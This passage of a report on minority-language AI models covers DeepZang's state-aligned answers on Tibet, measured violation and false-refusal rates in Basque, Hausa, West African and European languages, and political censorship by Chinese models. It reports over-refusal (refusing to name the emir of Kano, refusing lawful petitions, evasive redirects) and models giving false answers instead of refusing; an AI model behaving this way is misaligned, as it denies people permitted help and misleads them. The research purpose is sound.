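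Choknor has also stated a political aim. At the launch in March, Tenzin Norbu said the model would offer an authentic source on Tibetan culture, history and politics, "thereby preventing the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values". Global Times, which is state press, reported the statement, and Tibetan Review, which is critical of the state, quoted it from there in *China launches ‘World’s first Tibetan large language model’* (2026).

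### What DeepZang says about Tibet

The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, gives the most detailed outside account of the model's answers in *Deepzang the digital propaganda front in China’s Tibet narrative*. The group questioned the model in Tibetan and published translations of some of the exchanges.

When DeepZang was asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, its answer was that Tibet had been since ancient times and that nobody should harm ethnic unity. The reasons it gave for "Xizang", the Chinese name, replacing "Tibet" were national unity, the equality of nationalities and China's socialist system. It declined to explain what "Tibet independence" means.

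The answer on the Dalai Lama is the most revealing. It starts like an encyclopaedia entry, with the Mongol king who first gave the title and the meaning of the words in Sanskrit and Mongolian. It gives the 14th Dalai Lama's birthplace and even mentions his Nobel Peace Prize, but between the two it states that he "embarked on a path of betrayal towards the motherland", and it ends with a long list of accusations. The model can clearly recount Tibetan history in detail in Tibetan. The accusations closely match the Communist Party's position, but the exchange alone can't show whether they came from the training text, a backbone model or answers that someone wrote for the purpose.

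The campaign opposes Chinese policy in Tibet and chose which questions to ask and which answers to print. It does not say how often the model answered this way, and the model may answer users in India and Lhasa differently. But the questions are simple enough for anyone with the app to repeat, and the answers are consistent with both Chinese law and the company's stated aim. Chokyi summarizes the campaign's findings in *China Claimed a Tibetan AI First, Exiled Tibetans Say* but does not report a separate test.

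Tibetans inside China can't easily criticise the model in public, so their views are harder to find. The campaign looked at comments on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some users called the app a breakthrough for Tibetan. Others complained about the price, slow answers and translation errors, and pointed to free Chinese chatbots such as Doubao. A few thought the project was meant to improve the image of China's leader, Xi Jinping. These comments are only a selection, and people who feared trouble would not have posted.

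Opinion among exiles isn't uniform either. In the blog post *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI* (2026), Tsamtruk calls the model "welcome and necessary" on its face, because a language without AI tools risks being pushed aside, but insists on credit for earlier work in exile. In *China’s ‘first Tibetan AI’ claim contested as Dharamshala’s Monlam AI predates DeepZang*, Nyidon quotes Sophie Richardson, co-director of the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, who called the claims made for the model "linguistic erasure presented as a technological wonder".

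### Another Tibetan model

Tibetan exiles launched their own model, Monlam AI, in 2023, about three years before DeepZang. Its developer, the Monlam Tibetan IT Research Centre, is a non-profit in Dharamshala, the Indian town where the exile administration is based. A Tibetan monk, Geshe Lobsang Monlam, leads the work. According to Nyidon, the centre wants to preserve the language and its heritage "through a distinctly Tibetan perspective". StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It’s Dharmshala’s Monlam Vs China’s DeepZang* reports that the project's website has a section of blessings and guidance with pictures of the Dalai Lama.

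Monlam's model and DeepZang both work in Tibetan, but their makers hold opposite views on the Dalai Lama. Monlam's model isn't neutral either, because an exile organisation with close ties to Tibetan Buddhism chose its texts and aims. Some Tibetans, perhaps more secular ones, may not recognise their own views in it.

Comparing the two models would be a good test of how far values depend on a model's makers. Researchers could ask both the same hundred questions in Tibetan, some about politics and some about everyday matters such as marriage or medicine. If the answers differed only on politics, the makers' rules would be the likely cause. If they also differed on everyday matters, that would point to the corpus or the backbone. Tibetans in Lhasa would have trouble making the comparison because, according to the International Campaign for Tibet, China has blocked access to Monlam's services.

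## What the model refuses in a minority language

A model's values also show in what it refuses to do. A chatbot should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour but should help someone get rid of rats in the cellar, whichever language they write in. Models sometimes mishandle both kinds of request, and in a smaller language they may not understand the request at all.

### Two error rates

The *violation rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses:

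violation rate = harmful requests answered ÷ all harmful requests

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Suppose four chatbots each get 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Basque, with these invented results:

| Chatbot | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Harmless requests answered usefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 95% |
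| Barely understands Basque | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Refuses selectively | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The first chatbot has the lowest violation rate, but nobody would use it. The second has the lowest false refusal rate, but it helps anyone who asks how to poison someone. The last two have identical rates, although the third mostly produces text too muddled to harm or help anyone. Evaluations of a model that knows a language poorly therefore need to measure usefulness as well as the two rates.

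The harmless requests in a good test resemble the harmful ones. A model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" will also refuse to explain how to kill mould. A test whose harmless requests are all about recipes and train times would not reveal this.

### Why refusals learned in English carry over only partly

Developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A model turns each request into a long list of numbers, and the patterns in those numbers differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) builds on earlier research that links refusals to this difference. If a harmful request in Basque produces much the same pattern as its English translation, the model may refuse it without having been trained on any refusals in Basque.

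Faruna (2026) suggests in *LSR* that refusals are tied to English sequences of tokens, and that the same harmful intent expressed in a language with little training data doesn't reliably trigger them. This is a hypothesis, since Faruna measured refusals and not the model's internals. It fits earlier work cited in the paper, in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but by only 20% in poorly resourced ones.

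Poor knowledge of a language can also lower a model's violation rate, because a model that can hardly write Basque will struggle to give dangerous instructions in it. As the model learns the language, its violation rate may therefore rise before it falls.

### The Basque test

Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 requests in Basque, some clearly unsafe and others harmless but similar in wording. The requests covered self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. They adapted the requests to the Basque context and translated them into English to test each model on the same requests in both languages. Three people judged the answers and agreed 97% of the time on the unsafe requests and every time on the harmless ones.

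| Model | Violations, Basque | Violations, English | False refusals, Basque | False refusals, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed Llama, 8 billion parameters, unadapted | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, adapted to Basque | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain Llama, 8 billion, adapted to Basque | 44% | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| Instructed Llama, 70 billion, unadapted | 20% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, adapted to Basque (Latxa) | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

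Further training on Basque text and English instructions tripled the small model's violation rate in Basque. Sainz and colleagues explain that before this training, the model understood Basque so poorly that its answers were inconsistent but safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model already understood English, and its violation rate in English also rose, from 4% to 16%. The new training probably also undid some of the safety training Meta had given Llama.

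In the large model, the same recipe lowered the violation rate in Basque from 20% to 4%, matching the rate in English. Before adaptation, the model could already read Basque well enough to answer harmful requests in it, but it refused them less reliably than in English. Improving its Basque seems to have closed that gap.

All the rates are multiples of 4%, so the test presumably had 25 requests of each kind. The small model's increase and the large model's decrease would then each be only four answers, and differences this small could easily be chance. The zeros are uncertain too, since a model that wrongly refuses one harmless request in ten would still refuse none of 25 about 7% of the time.

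The version that started from plain Llama had the highest violation rate in the test, another sign that a project starting from that model needs its own safety training. Sainz and colleagues did not add safety training to their models, though they note that a model for public release would typically need it.

### Hausa: safe because it can't answer

Tests of refusals in minority languages are rare, and the closest other evidence comes from widely spoken languages with little training data. One is Hausa, which has more than 200 million speakers in West Africa, according to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The team trained four further versions of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B.

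Two versions learned by imitating suitable answers. One had 3,000 examples that people had corrected after machine translation, and the other had these plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. The team then gave a copy of each some preference training, with a better and a worse answer to every request. Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The last two columns are scores out of 100:

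| Version | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 0% | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 0% | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Preference training, 3,000 examples | 0% | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Preference training, 10,000 examples | 0% | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

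No version of the model was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The perfect violation rates mean little, because the judge counted any reply without harmful content as safe. For example, when asked how to steal candles from an American shop, the original model rambled about the shop in poor Hausa.

Imitation improved the model's Hausa but made it refuse too much. The version with 3,000 examples even declined to name the emir of Kano, the traditional ruler of a large Hausa city. Preference training removed most of these false refusals, but the quality of the Hausa collapsed again. The method, direct preference optimisation, reduces

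loss = −log σ(β(w − l)),

where w is how far training has raised the log-probability of the better answer, l is the same for the worse answer, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between w and l counts. The loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one drops faster, so nothing in the formula rewards fluent Hausa.

Even the low helpfulness scores may be too high, because Gemini, the judge, rated a wrong answer as helpful and of high quality. In that answer, the version with 10,000 imitation examples described *dahu*, a Hausa dish made from millet, as an organisation that looks after animals.

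The study's 7,000 uncorrected translations clearly helped with imitation training, which is encouraging for languages with little funding for human correction. They did almost nothing for preference training, because their pairs contrasted two safe answers instead of a safe and a harmful one. The people who corrected the other 3,000 had to restore harmful meanings that machine translation had softened, so a safety test made by machine translation alone may be easier than it looks.

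### Four West African languages

Faruna tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Of the four African languages, only Igala, with roughly 2 million speakers, is clearly a minority language. The other three each have tens of millions of speakers.

Faruna defines the loss of refusals in a language L as

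loss(L) = 1 − (refusal rate in L ÷ refusal rate in English).

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61. Faruna's published figure, 0.55, is the simple difference between the two rates. With only 14 requests, each accounts for about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point difference between Hausa and Igala is smaller than the effect of one request and doesn't show that the smaller language fares worse.

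The drop in refusals from English is much larger, at five to eight requests, but the method probably exaggerates it. A program classified replies by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a long refusal written in Igala as an answer. The requests in the African languages also weren't translations of the English ones and differed from them in style. But Faruna documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages, so some of the failures were real.

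The two studies give refusal rates for Hausa of 100% and 40%. They tested different models, and they also counted refusals differently, so that one could count gibberish as a refusal and the other could count a refusal as an answer. To get a trustworthy figure, a public project needs people who read the language, as in the Basque test.

### Training refusals in one language or twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 12 European languages. All are official languages of states, so none is a minority language in its own country, but far less text exists in Slovenian, Latvian and Lithuanian than in English. The team started from versions of Llama whose refusals other developers had removed, which made the effect of new training easy to see. Before the new training, the models gave harmful answers to roughly 60–70% of harmful requests.

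The team then used preference training, with a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one. Each language had 1,400 test requests. The violation rates afterwards were:

| Languages in training | Small model, six larger languages | Small model, six smaller languages | Large model, six larger languages | Large model, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
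| Six larger languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Training in English carried over to other languages surprisingly well, given how often the models had answered before. But the large model still had a violation rate of 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. Part of that difference may come from quantity, because the multilingual training used twelve times as many examples (34,668 compared with 2,889). A fairer comparison would spread 2,889 examples over the twelve languages.

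In the small model, English-only training left fewer violations in the smaller languages than training in all twelve, which seems to reverse the result. However, that model often replied in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Another model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a violation rate below 2% because it almost always gave the same one-line refusal in English. That refusal doesn't count as a violation, but it would be a poor reply to a Slovenian teenager who has just written about self-harm.

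Refusals carried over better between related languages. The small model's violation rate in Polish was 3.9% when it was trained only on Czech and 33% when it was trained only on Latvian. A Galician model might therefore benefit from training on refusals in Portuguese or Spanish, but Basque has no living relatives. The Latxa result suggests that in a large model, refusals can carry over even without a related language.

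The multilingual training barely affected the models' general knowledge. But the main results don't include a false refusal rate, so the safest version may also refuse harmless requests more often.

A small language may not need thousands of new safety examples. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hindi project that translated only high-risk examples, and another method that teaches a model to reason briefly before refusing, using as few as 1,000 examples. A third method carried refusals from English into Swahili and Yoruba without sample answers in those languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) adds safety data in ten African languages, pairing unsafe requests with refusals and safe requests with ordinary answers. Including safe requests should help limit false refusals.

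### Whose idea of harm?

Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help to exploit a child or poison a neighbour. If it refuses such requests in English but complies in Igala, it has failed by its developers' own standard, and the obvious remedy is more training in Igala. More training can't settle cases where people disagree about whether the model should refuse. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite research that similarly distinguishes "global" from "local" harms.

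Their list of 14 kinds of harm comes from Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter. Lemofouet and colleagues started from a different list and dropped copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse, which they considered irrelevant to the Hausa context. They also told the judge about locally sensitive topics, including conflicts between Fulani people and farmers, extremism linked to Boko Haram, false claims about traditional medicine, and the manipulation of religious authority. This is an attempt at a local standard, but a Hausa speaker whose private messages have leaked might well consider privacy violations relevant.

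Local law accounts for some disagreements. Cannabis is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so a question about growing it may be a request for gardening advice or for help committing a crime. Speakers of a language spoken on both sides of a border, such as Basque, can live under different laws, and a model can't tell from the language alone which laws apply.

A devout community may want a chatbot to decline jokes about its saints, while its less devout members may resent the refusal. A general rule against offensive content doesn't settle whose preference the chatbot should follow.

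**Restricted community knowledge** is harder to recognise from outside. For example, Tibetan Buddhism traditionally reserves some tantric instructions for initiated students. The exile model Monlam is designed to work with Buddhist texts, according to StratNews Global, so its makers may have to decide whether it should explain such passages to anyone who asks. Llama Guard's list has categories for privacy and intellectual property but none for knowledge that a community keeps to itself. Training a model on that list would not teach it to refuse these requests, and a standard test would not count its answer as a violation.

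Requests about political history are hard to screen because the same words occur in research and in propaganda. A Basque pupil may ask why the armed separatist group ETA had supporters in the 1970s, and a model that treats every mention of ETA as support for terrorism would refuse this reasonable question. *AfriGuard* has a category for political and societal manipulation, with an example in which the model declines to write a speech making unsubstantiated allegations of foreign-backed coups. That refusal seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which allegations are unsubstantiated, and governments and their opponents often disagree.

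### Political refusals by language

Several studies have measured political refusals, nearly all in the world's largest languages. Lim and Röttger (2026) note in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that little evidence exists on how political bias varies between languages.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, provides the most direct comparison of refusals in Chinese and English. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five less than 3%. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered much less than where the model came from.

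China's rules forbid content that undermines national unity, and the model with the 10% rate came out before they took effect. Pan and Xu therefore think regulation is an important cause, though their comparison can't prove it. They also found that models sometimes gave a false answer instead of refusing. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

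*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Two Russian models refused very often in Russian, but the Chinese models did not clearly refuse more in Chinese, and two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused most often in Arabic. These results may differ from Pan and Xu's because asking a model to describe a politician is often less sensitive than asking about a banned protest.

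Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the effect of the country. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The models refused this often in English:

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
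| Four from China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two smaller open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused more often when the request involved organising other people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Going by this pattern, the models would probably refuse to help a Tibetan with a lawful petition for more teaching in Tibetan, whether or not it criticised the government.

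In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. These evasions made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only open refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

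### Tibetan and Uyghur

No measured political refusal rates for Tibetan or Uyghur appear to have been published. The available evidence for Tibetan consists of individual exchanges with DeepZang. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, when users asked in Tibetan about the Dalai Lama as a religious leader, the app told them to ask about "legally compliant content". The app also declined to explain "Tibetan independence", calling the question "somewhat sensitive" in the translation given by Tibet Nu's *Deepzang* (2026). Both exchanges come from the same campaign's test, so they do not independently confirm each other.

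The question about independence shows how much a false refusal rate depends on who judges the refusals. The campaign counts this refusal as an error because it considers asking what a phrase means harmless, but a reviewer applying China's content rules might count it as correct. The two could report very different rates from the same responses.

The existing Tibetan safety test, part of *TLUE* (2025), uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model picks the safe option from a list rather than whether it refuses a request. Most of the models covered scored below the 36.7% expected from guessing, which may simply mean that they can't read Tibetan well. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 58.5%. *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025) lists the test's eight categories, which range from physical health to privacy and property, and none is specifically political.

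Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by asking the same lawful requests in Tibetan, Uyghur, Chinese and English, again changing only the place. They would also need to ask everyday questions to find out whether a model understands the language at all. Fluent readers would have to sort the replies into help, open refusal, evasion and gibberish. Readers inside China could face risks for doing this work, so researchers would probably have to recruit readers abroad.

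## Who has the right to set the norms

Someone has to decide what counts as good Basque or Romansh in a public model, and also what counts as a suitable tone or a wrongful refusal. The state, a language academy and organisations of speakers can each claim the job, and some people would rather leave it to everyday usage. Those who favour official norms have the simplest argument:

1. A public model used in schools and offices acts as a language authority.
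2. Public authorities should follow publicly recognised norms.
3. The academy or the state is the recognised source of those norms.
4. So the model should follow the academy or the state.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so the dispute is about the premises.

### Is a chatbot a language authority?

Platzgummer and colleagues cite the linguist Ana Deumert's view that a standard language differs from other conventions because institutions enforce it. By this test, a chatbot becomes an authority when an institution enforces the norms it follows. If a school used a chatbot to mark essays, a pupil who wrote the western Basque *dozu* instead of the standard *duzu* might lose marks.

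One objection is that most people who use chatbots are under no pressure to adopt their norms. Latxa, the Basque model, has a few thousand registered users, and any of them can ignore its spelling, because government funding doesn't make a model's norms binding.

People copy what they read even when nobody makes them, and a learner with no Basque-speaking neighbours may get more written Basque from a chatbot than from any person. Defenders of an official norm can cite this, but it shows that the model has influence, which is weaker than authority. The model has authority when it marks exams or writes official letters, and much less when it makes small talk, so its authority can't justify an official norm for everything it writes.

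### Should public bodies always follow official norms?

The main argument for the second premise is fairness. People who learned one spelling at school can expect the tax office to use it, and an official shouldn't replace it with a personal preference.

Public bodies already use and accept a lot of language that no academy has approved. Raidió na Gaeltachta, Ireland's public Irish-language radio station, broadcasts in the regional dialects. Public hospitals don't expect patients to describe their pain in the standard language.

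Defenders of the standard usually reply that official norms apply to what an institution writes, not to how its staff talk or what they have to understand. This is a good reply, but it implies that a public model would have to understand dialects well even if it never wrote them, which may be more than these defenders want. Platzgummer and colleagues warn that an automated public service may misunderstand or ignore people who write to it in dialect.

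A more serious objection is that states sometimes set norms against the speakers' interests. According to Kayser-Bril, Moscow imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on the languages of the Soviet Union in the mid-1930s because it regarded alphabets that didn't look Russian as seditious. Turkey banned Kurdish from public use from 1923 to 1991, so a Turkish developer who followed the official norm in 1980 would have written no Kurdish. The premise therefore holds only if speakers have some realistic way to change the norm.

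### Who recognises the academy?

The third premise is doubtful where two bodies claim authority over the same language, as in Valencia, or where speakers reject the official body. It also leaves open who does the recognising. Smart and colleagues note that some Indigenous communities see their language as belonging to the land, and that communities may have their own understanding of who owns a language. A law that names an academy doesn't settle that question for these communities.

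A defender of following the legal standard can argue that a parliament is better placed than a team of engineers to decide which norms a model should use. The law is at least public, and voters can get it changed. Romansh speakers got it changed in 2011, when the parliament of Grisons allowed schoolbooks in the regional idioms again. Tibetans in China, however, have no comparable way to change the rules for their language.

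The law may also recognise more than one norm. Norway has two written standards, and Grisons lets schools teach in the Romansh idioms. In both places, following official norms means writing more than one variety. The argument for following official norms does not justify using Rumantsch Grischun alone, because, as Vamvas and colleagues note, its creators explicitly introduced it as a complement to the idioms.

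Academies also have limited authority. Euskaltzaindia, the Basque academy, can decide where to write the letter *h*, but it has no mandate to decide whether a chatbot should answer in bullet points or explain why the armed group ETA had supporters. Even if the academy's claim to set norms were fully justified, it would cover only the model's spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and someone else would have to decide about tone, values and refusals.

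### What each claimant knows, and whom it leaves out

| Claimant | Special knowledge | Answers to | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Law, administrative terms, the needs of schools | Voters, most of whom may speak another language, or a ruling party | Speakers across the border and groups too small to swing a vote |
| Academy | Grammar, dictionaries, the history of the language | Its members and whoever appoints or funds them | People whose forms it didn't codify |
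| Speakers' organisation | What its members need and who speaks the language well | Members and donors | Speakers who never join, or who disagree with activists |
| Everyday usage, as researchers record it | What people actually say and write | Nobody | People who write little or stay offline |

Whoever collects everyday usage decides whose messages count, even though usage looks like the most democratic of the four. Usage can also conflict with people's opinions about language. Platzgummer and colleagues note that more people accept standard languages as "best" than use them, so a researcher who asked people which form a chatbot should write might get a different answer from one who read their text messages.

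The state has the most money but usually knows the least about how people talk at home. An academy knows much more about the language but may have spent decades defending one form of it. Speakers' organisations seem best placed to judge a model's writing in dialect, provided they represent more than their most committed members.

### Arrangements that already exist

Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, advised on the Zurich translation system and now offers it on its own website. One of its staff, Ignacio Pérez Prat, co-authored the study by Vamvas and colleagues. Lia Rumantscha had commissioned the Rumantsch Grischun standard, and it can offer machine translation into all six varieties without giving up that standard. Vamvas and colleagues say the community strongly needs translation that distinguishes between the varieties, since they are often mutually unintelligible.

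This arrangement combines two claimants, with the university supplying the engineering and the speakers' organisation offering the service to the public. It works partly because Lia Rumantscha is largely publicly funded. It also covers only translation, so nobody has yet had to agree on what opinions a Romansh chatbot should express.

Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, does not appear to have a formal say in Latxa, a Basque language model. It hardly needs one to influence the spelling, since almost all Basque text already follows its standard and the developers told every chatbot in their public evaluation to use it. The drawback is that nobody from the academy was involved to explain that the standard is not better than the dialects, a point its president once took care to make.

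Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster run by local tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud for a speech recognition system, and some 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours of speech in about ten days. The broadcaster also holds decades of interviews with elders. It regards itself as the guardian of these recordings, not their owner. Its licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship (*kaitiakitanga*), lets others use the data only with permission and for purposes that benefit Māori.

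Te Hiku shows that a small organisation can collect a lot of speech if people trust it. But it controls only its own archive, and a licence can't protect recordings that a company finds elsewhere on the web. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio, and Te Hiku publicly criticised it for doing so.

The Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia, have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The three parliaments jointly run Sámi Giellagáldu, a language body that decides on spelling and new terms across the borders. Its decisions can reach software quite directly. The Divvun group at the university in Tromsø makes Sámi keyboards and spellcheckers from written rules and dictionaries, so when the norm changes, a linguist can change the rule. A language model has no such rule to edit, so its developers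 would have to retrain it or correct its output afterwards.

The Sámi arrangement meets the condition on the second premise better than most, because speakers elect the people responsible for the language body. It still leaves some speakers out. Sámi in Russia have no state-recognised parliament, and North Sámi could easily dominate a shared project because it has many more speakers than the other Sámi languages.

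### When community review becomes policing

Letting speakers make the decisions can allow one faction to define what counts as authentic regional speech. Platzgummer and colleagues want civil society organisations to audit models, for example by looking for answers that break local norms or push users towards the standard. They add that such review can turn into this kind of "internal language-policing".

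This could happen to an idiom with only a few willing reviewers. A reviewer from one village might mark a neighbouring village's word as an error. Someone who cares enough to volunteer may also object to German loanwords that everybody uses. The developers would then train the model on these verdicts, and other speakers would learn from the chatbot that their ordinary words are wrong. The reviewers would have created a new standard without the public debate that an academy has to face.

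In the Romansh ratings, pairwise agreement between two people rating the same item was about 69% for fluency and below 60% for accuracy. But their overall rankings of the translation systems were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92 for fluency. So a small panel can tell which of several models writes better, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a particular phrase is acceptable. The two Vallader raters never judged the same item, so their ratings can't show whether they had the same idea of good Vallader.

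Project leaders can reduce the risk by having at least two people from different places judge each answer and recording their disagreements, instead of letting the most senior person decide. They can also ask the judges "Would anyone you know say this?" instead of "Is this correct?", which allows more variation. A model that has to write official letters may still need the stricter question.

### Two models at the same price

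Suppose a government can afford only one of two models. The first reads and writes the official standard without mistakes, but elders, who don't use that standard, find its answers hard to follow and are often misunderstood. The second handles every dialect but makes mistakes in all of them, more in some than in others.

An education ministry would probably choose the first model, because it can check the output against a dictionary and a wrong word in an official letter could cost someone money. A health service in the same government might well prefer the second, since many of its patients are old.

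Most academies would also choose the first model, because learners might copy the second model's mistakes. But their choice depends on whose standard the first model follows. The Quechua academy in Cusco insists on writing five vowels, so it would be unlikely to welcome a model that writes three, even if that model made no mistakes.

Speakers' organisations would disagree about which model to choose, depending on who their members are. Pro Idioms, which campaigned against Rumantsch Grischun in schools, would presumably choose the second model despite its mistakes. An association of adults learning Basque in Bilbao would have good reasons to choose the first.

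People who trust everyday usage would put both models online and see which one users came back to. But the elders might try the first model once, give up and ask their questions in Spanish, and the usage figures would then count only satisfied users.

A little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *s* be the share of speakers who are comfortable with the standard. Suppose the first model always helps them and helps everyone else a fraction *a* of the time, while the second helps people a fraction *b* of the time on average. The first model helps more often overall if

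s + (1 − s) × a > b.

With invented values of 0.3 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, this is true when more than about 57% of speakers are comfortable with the standard. The first model would then be the better choice for Basque but the worse one for Romansh, if Rumantsch Grischun were the standard. Someone who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the second model for both languages, as long as it helps speakers of the dialect it handles worst more than 30% of the time. So the disagreement is partly about a factual question, how many people use the standard, and partly about whether to maximise the average or protect the worst-served speakers.

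A model that works flawlessly in the standard variety but fails speakers of other varieties is a riskier choice where those speakers would switch to another language. Platzgummer and colleagues expect speakers of South Tyrolean German to use Standard German, which they know well, and think this poses little danger to the dialect at present. The researchers are much more worried about Southern Kurdish. If developers offer its speakers Central Kurdish instead, some may adopt it, while others may stop using Kurdish online altogether and switch to Persian or Arabic, one of which most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know.

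Projects can sometimes avoid the dilemma. In South Tyrol, local institutions wanted automatic transcripts and subtitles for recordings in dialect. Researchers adapted Whisper to the task and cut its word error rate from 56% to 12%, according to Platzgummer and colleagues. The system transcribes dialect speech into Standard German, which suits South Tyrol because people there already write in Standard German. The same approach wouldn't help anyone who wanted to read Sutsilvan.

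### Giving national text to large companies

A government can also try to influence the models that most people already use. Estonian is the majority language of its own state, but it has only about a million speakers and faces many of the same problems as Basque. The Institute of the Estonian Language manages a large national corpus of digital texts, and Estonian officials have tried to persuade the big AI developers to train on it. Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism* describes the dispute that followed.

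The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued that the corpus would help models account for Estonia's cultural context and improve services for Estonian speakers. The ministry announced in a press release that Meta was the second company to be given access. Prime Minister Kristen Michal and the culture minister, Heidy Purga, objected that the country's media archives "should not be given away lightly and for free". The ministry then changed the release to describe Meta as the second company to be "interested".

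Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, said that Meta had no exclusive access and that the state had been trying since 2020, so far without success, to persuade major developers to use the corpus. This weakens the complaint about giving the text away, because the state could not have sold it without a willing buyer. But while the state gains if every chatbot writes good Estonian, the newspapers whose articles are in the archives may lose readers to those chatbots and get nothing in return.

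The education minister, Kristina Kallas, supported sharing the corpus because Estonian could otherwise disappear from new technology. This is a strong reason for a language with few speakers. Most people will use the best-known chatbots whatever their government builds, and better Estonian in those chatbots would reach more people than a national model could.

The remaining objection is about control. AI entrepreneur Indrek Seppo thinks the corpus would teach models Estonian but not how Estonians think, so children might "speak Estonian with AI, but with an American mindset". The Latxa results support part of this worry, since training on Basque text greatly improved the model's knowledge of Basque culture but hardly changed its scores on social bias. A government that hands over text also has no say in how the company filters it or what the chatbot later refuses to discuss. Liina Kersna,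 who chairs the Estonian parliament's cultural affairs committee, suggested a domestic model as an option.

A government could share a corpus and also build its own model from it. It could attach conditions to the shared text, such as keeping labels that show which texts are in a regional variety. But Estonia's years of failed persuasion suggest that a large company might do without the data.

Some minorities may not want good models of their language at all. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could be used to eavesdrop on Roma people and increase policing. People who have reason to distrust the police can benefit from speaking a language that machines understand poorly.

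### Publishing the dialect gap

Platzgummer and colleagues propose that developers measure and report a "dialect gap", and that governments require or reward this. They define it as how much worse a model performs in dialects than in English. That definition combines two different problems:

English − dialect = (English − standard) + (standard − dialect).

Suppose a model scores 90 in English, 80 in standard Basque and 74 in the dialect of Bizkaia. The reported gap between English and the dialect is 16 points, made up of 10 points between English and standard Basque and 6 between standard Basque and the dialect. If the developer raised both Basque scores by 8 points, the reported gap would halve, but the dialect would still score 6 points below standard Basque. Developers should therefore publish the two smaller gaps separately.

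Good figures also require a large enough test. The Navarrese part of the Basque dialect test apparently had only 63 sentences. A score near 70% would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so a fairly large gap between varieties could be missed, or one could appear where none exists. If each variety had its own sentences, each would need roughly 650 to distinguish a 5-point gap from chance. Translating the same sentences into every variety, as the Romansh team did, makes smaller tests more informative.

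The cost is probably manageable. Platzgummer and colleagues mention an expert-reviewed set of knowledge questions in 29 languages that cost nearly $80,000 to develop, or under $3,000 a language. A dialect with no settled spelling would be harder and probably more expensive.

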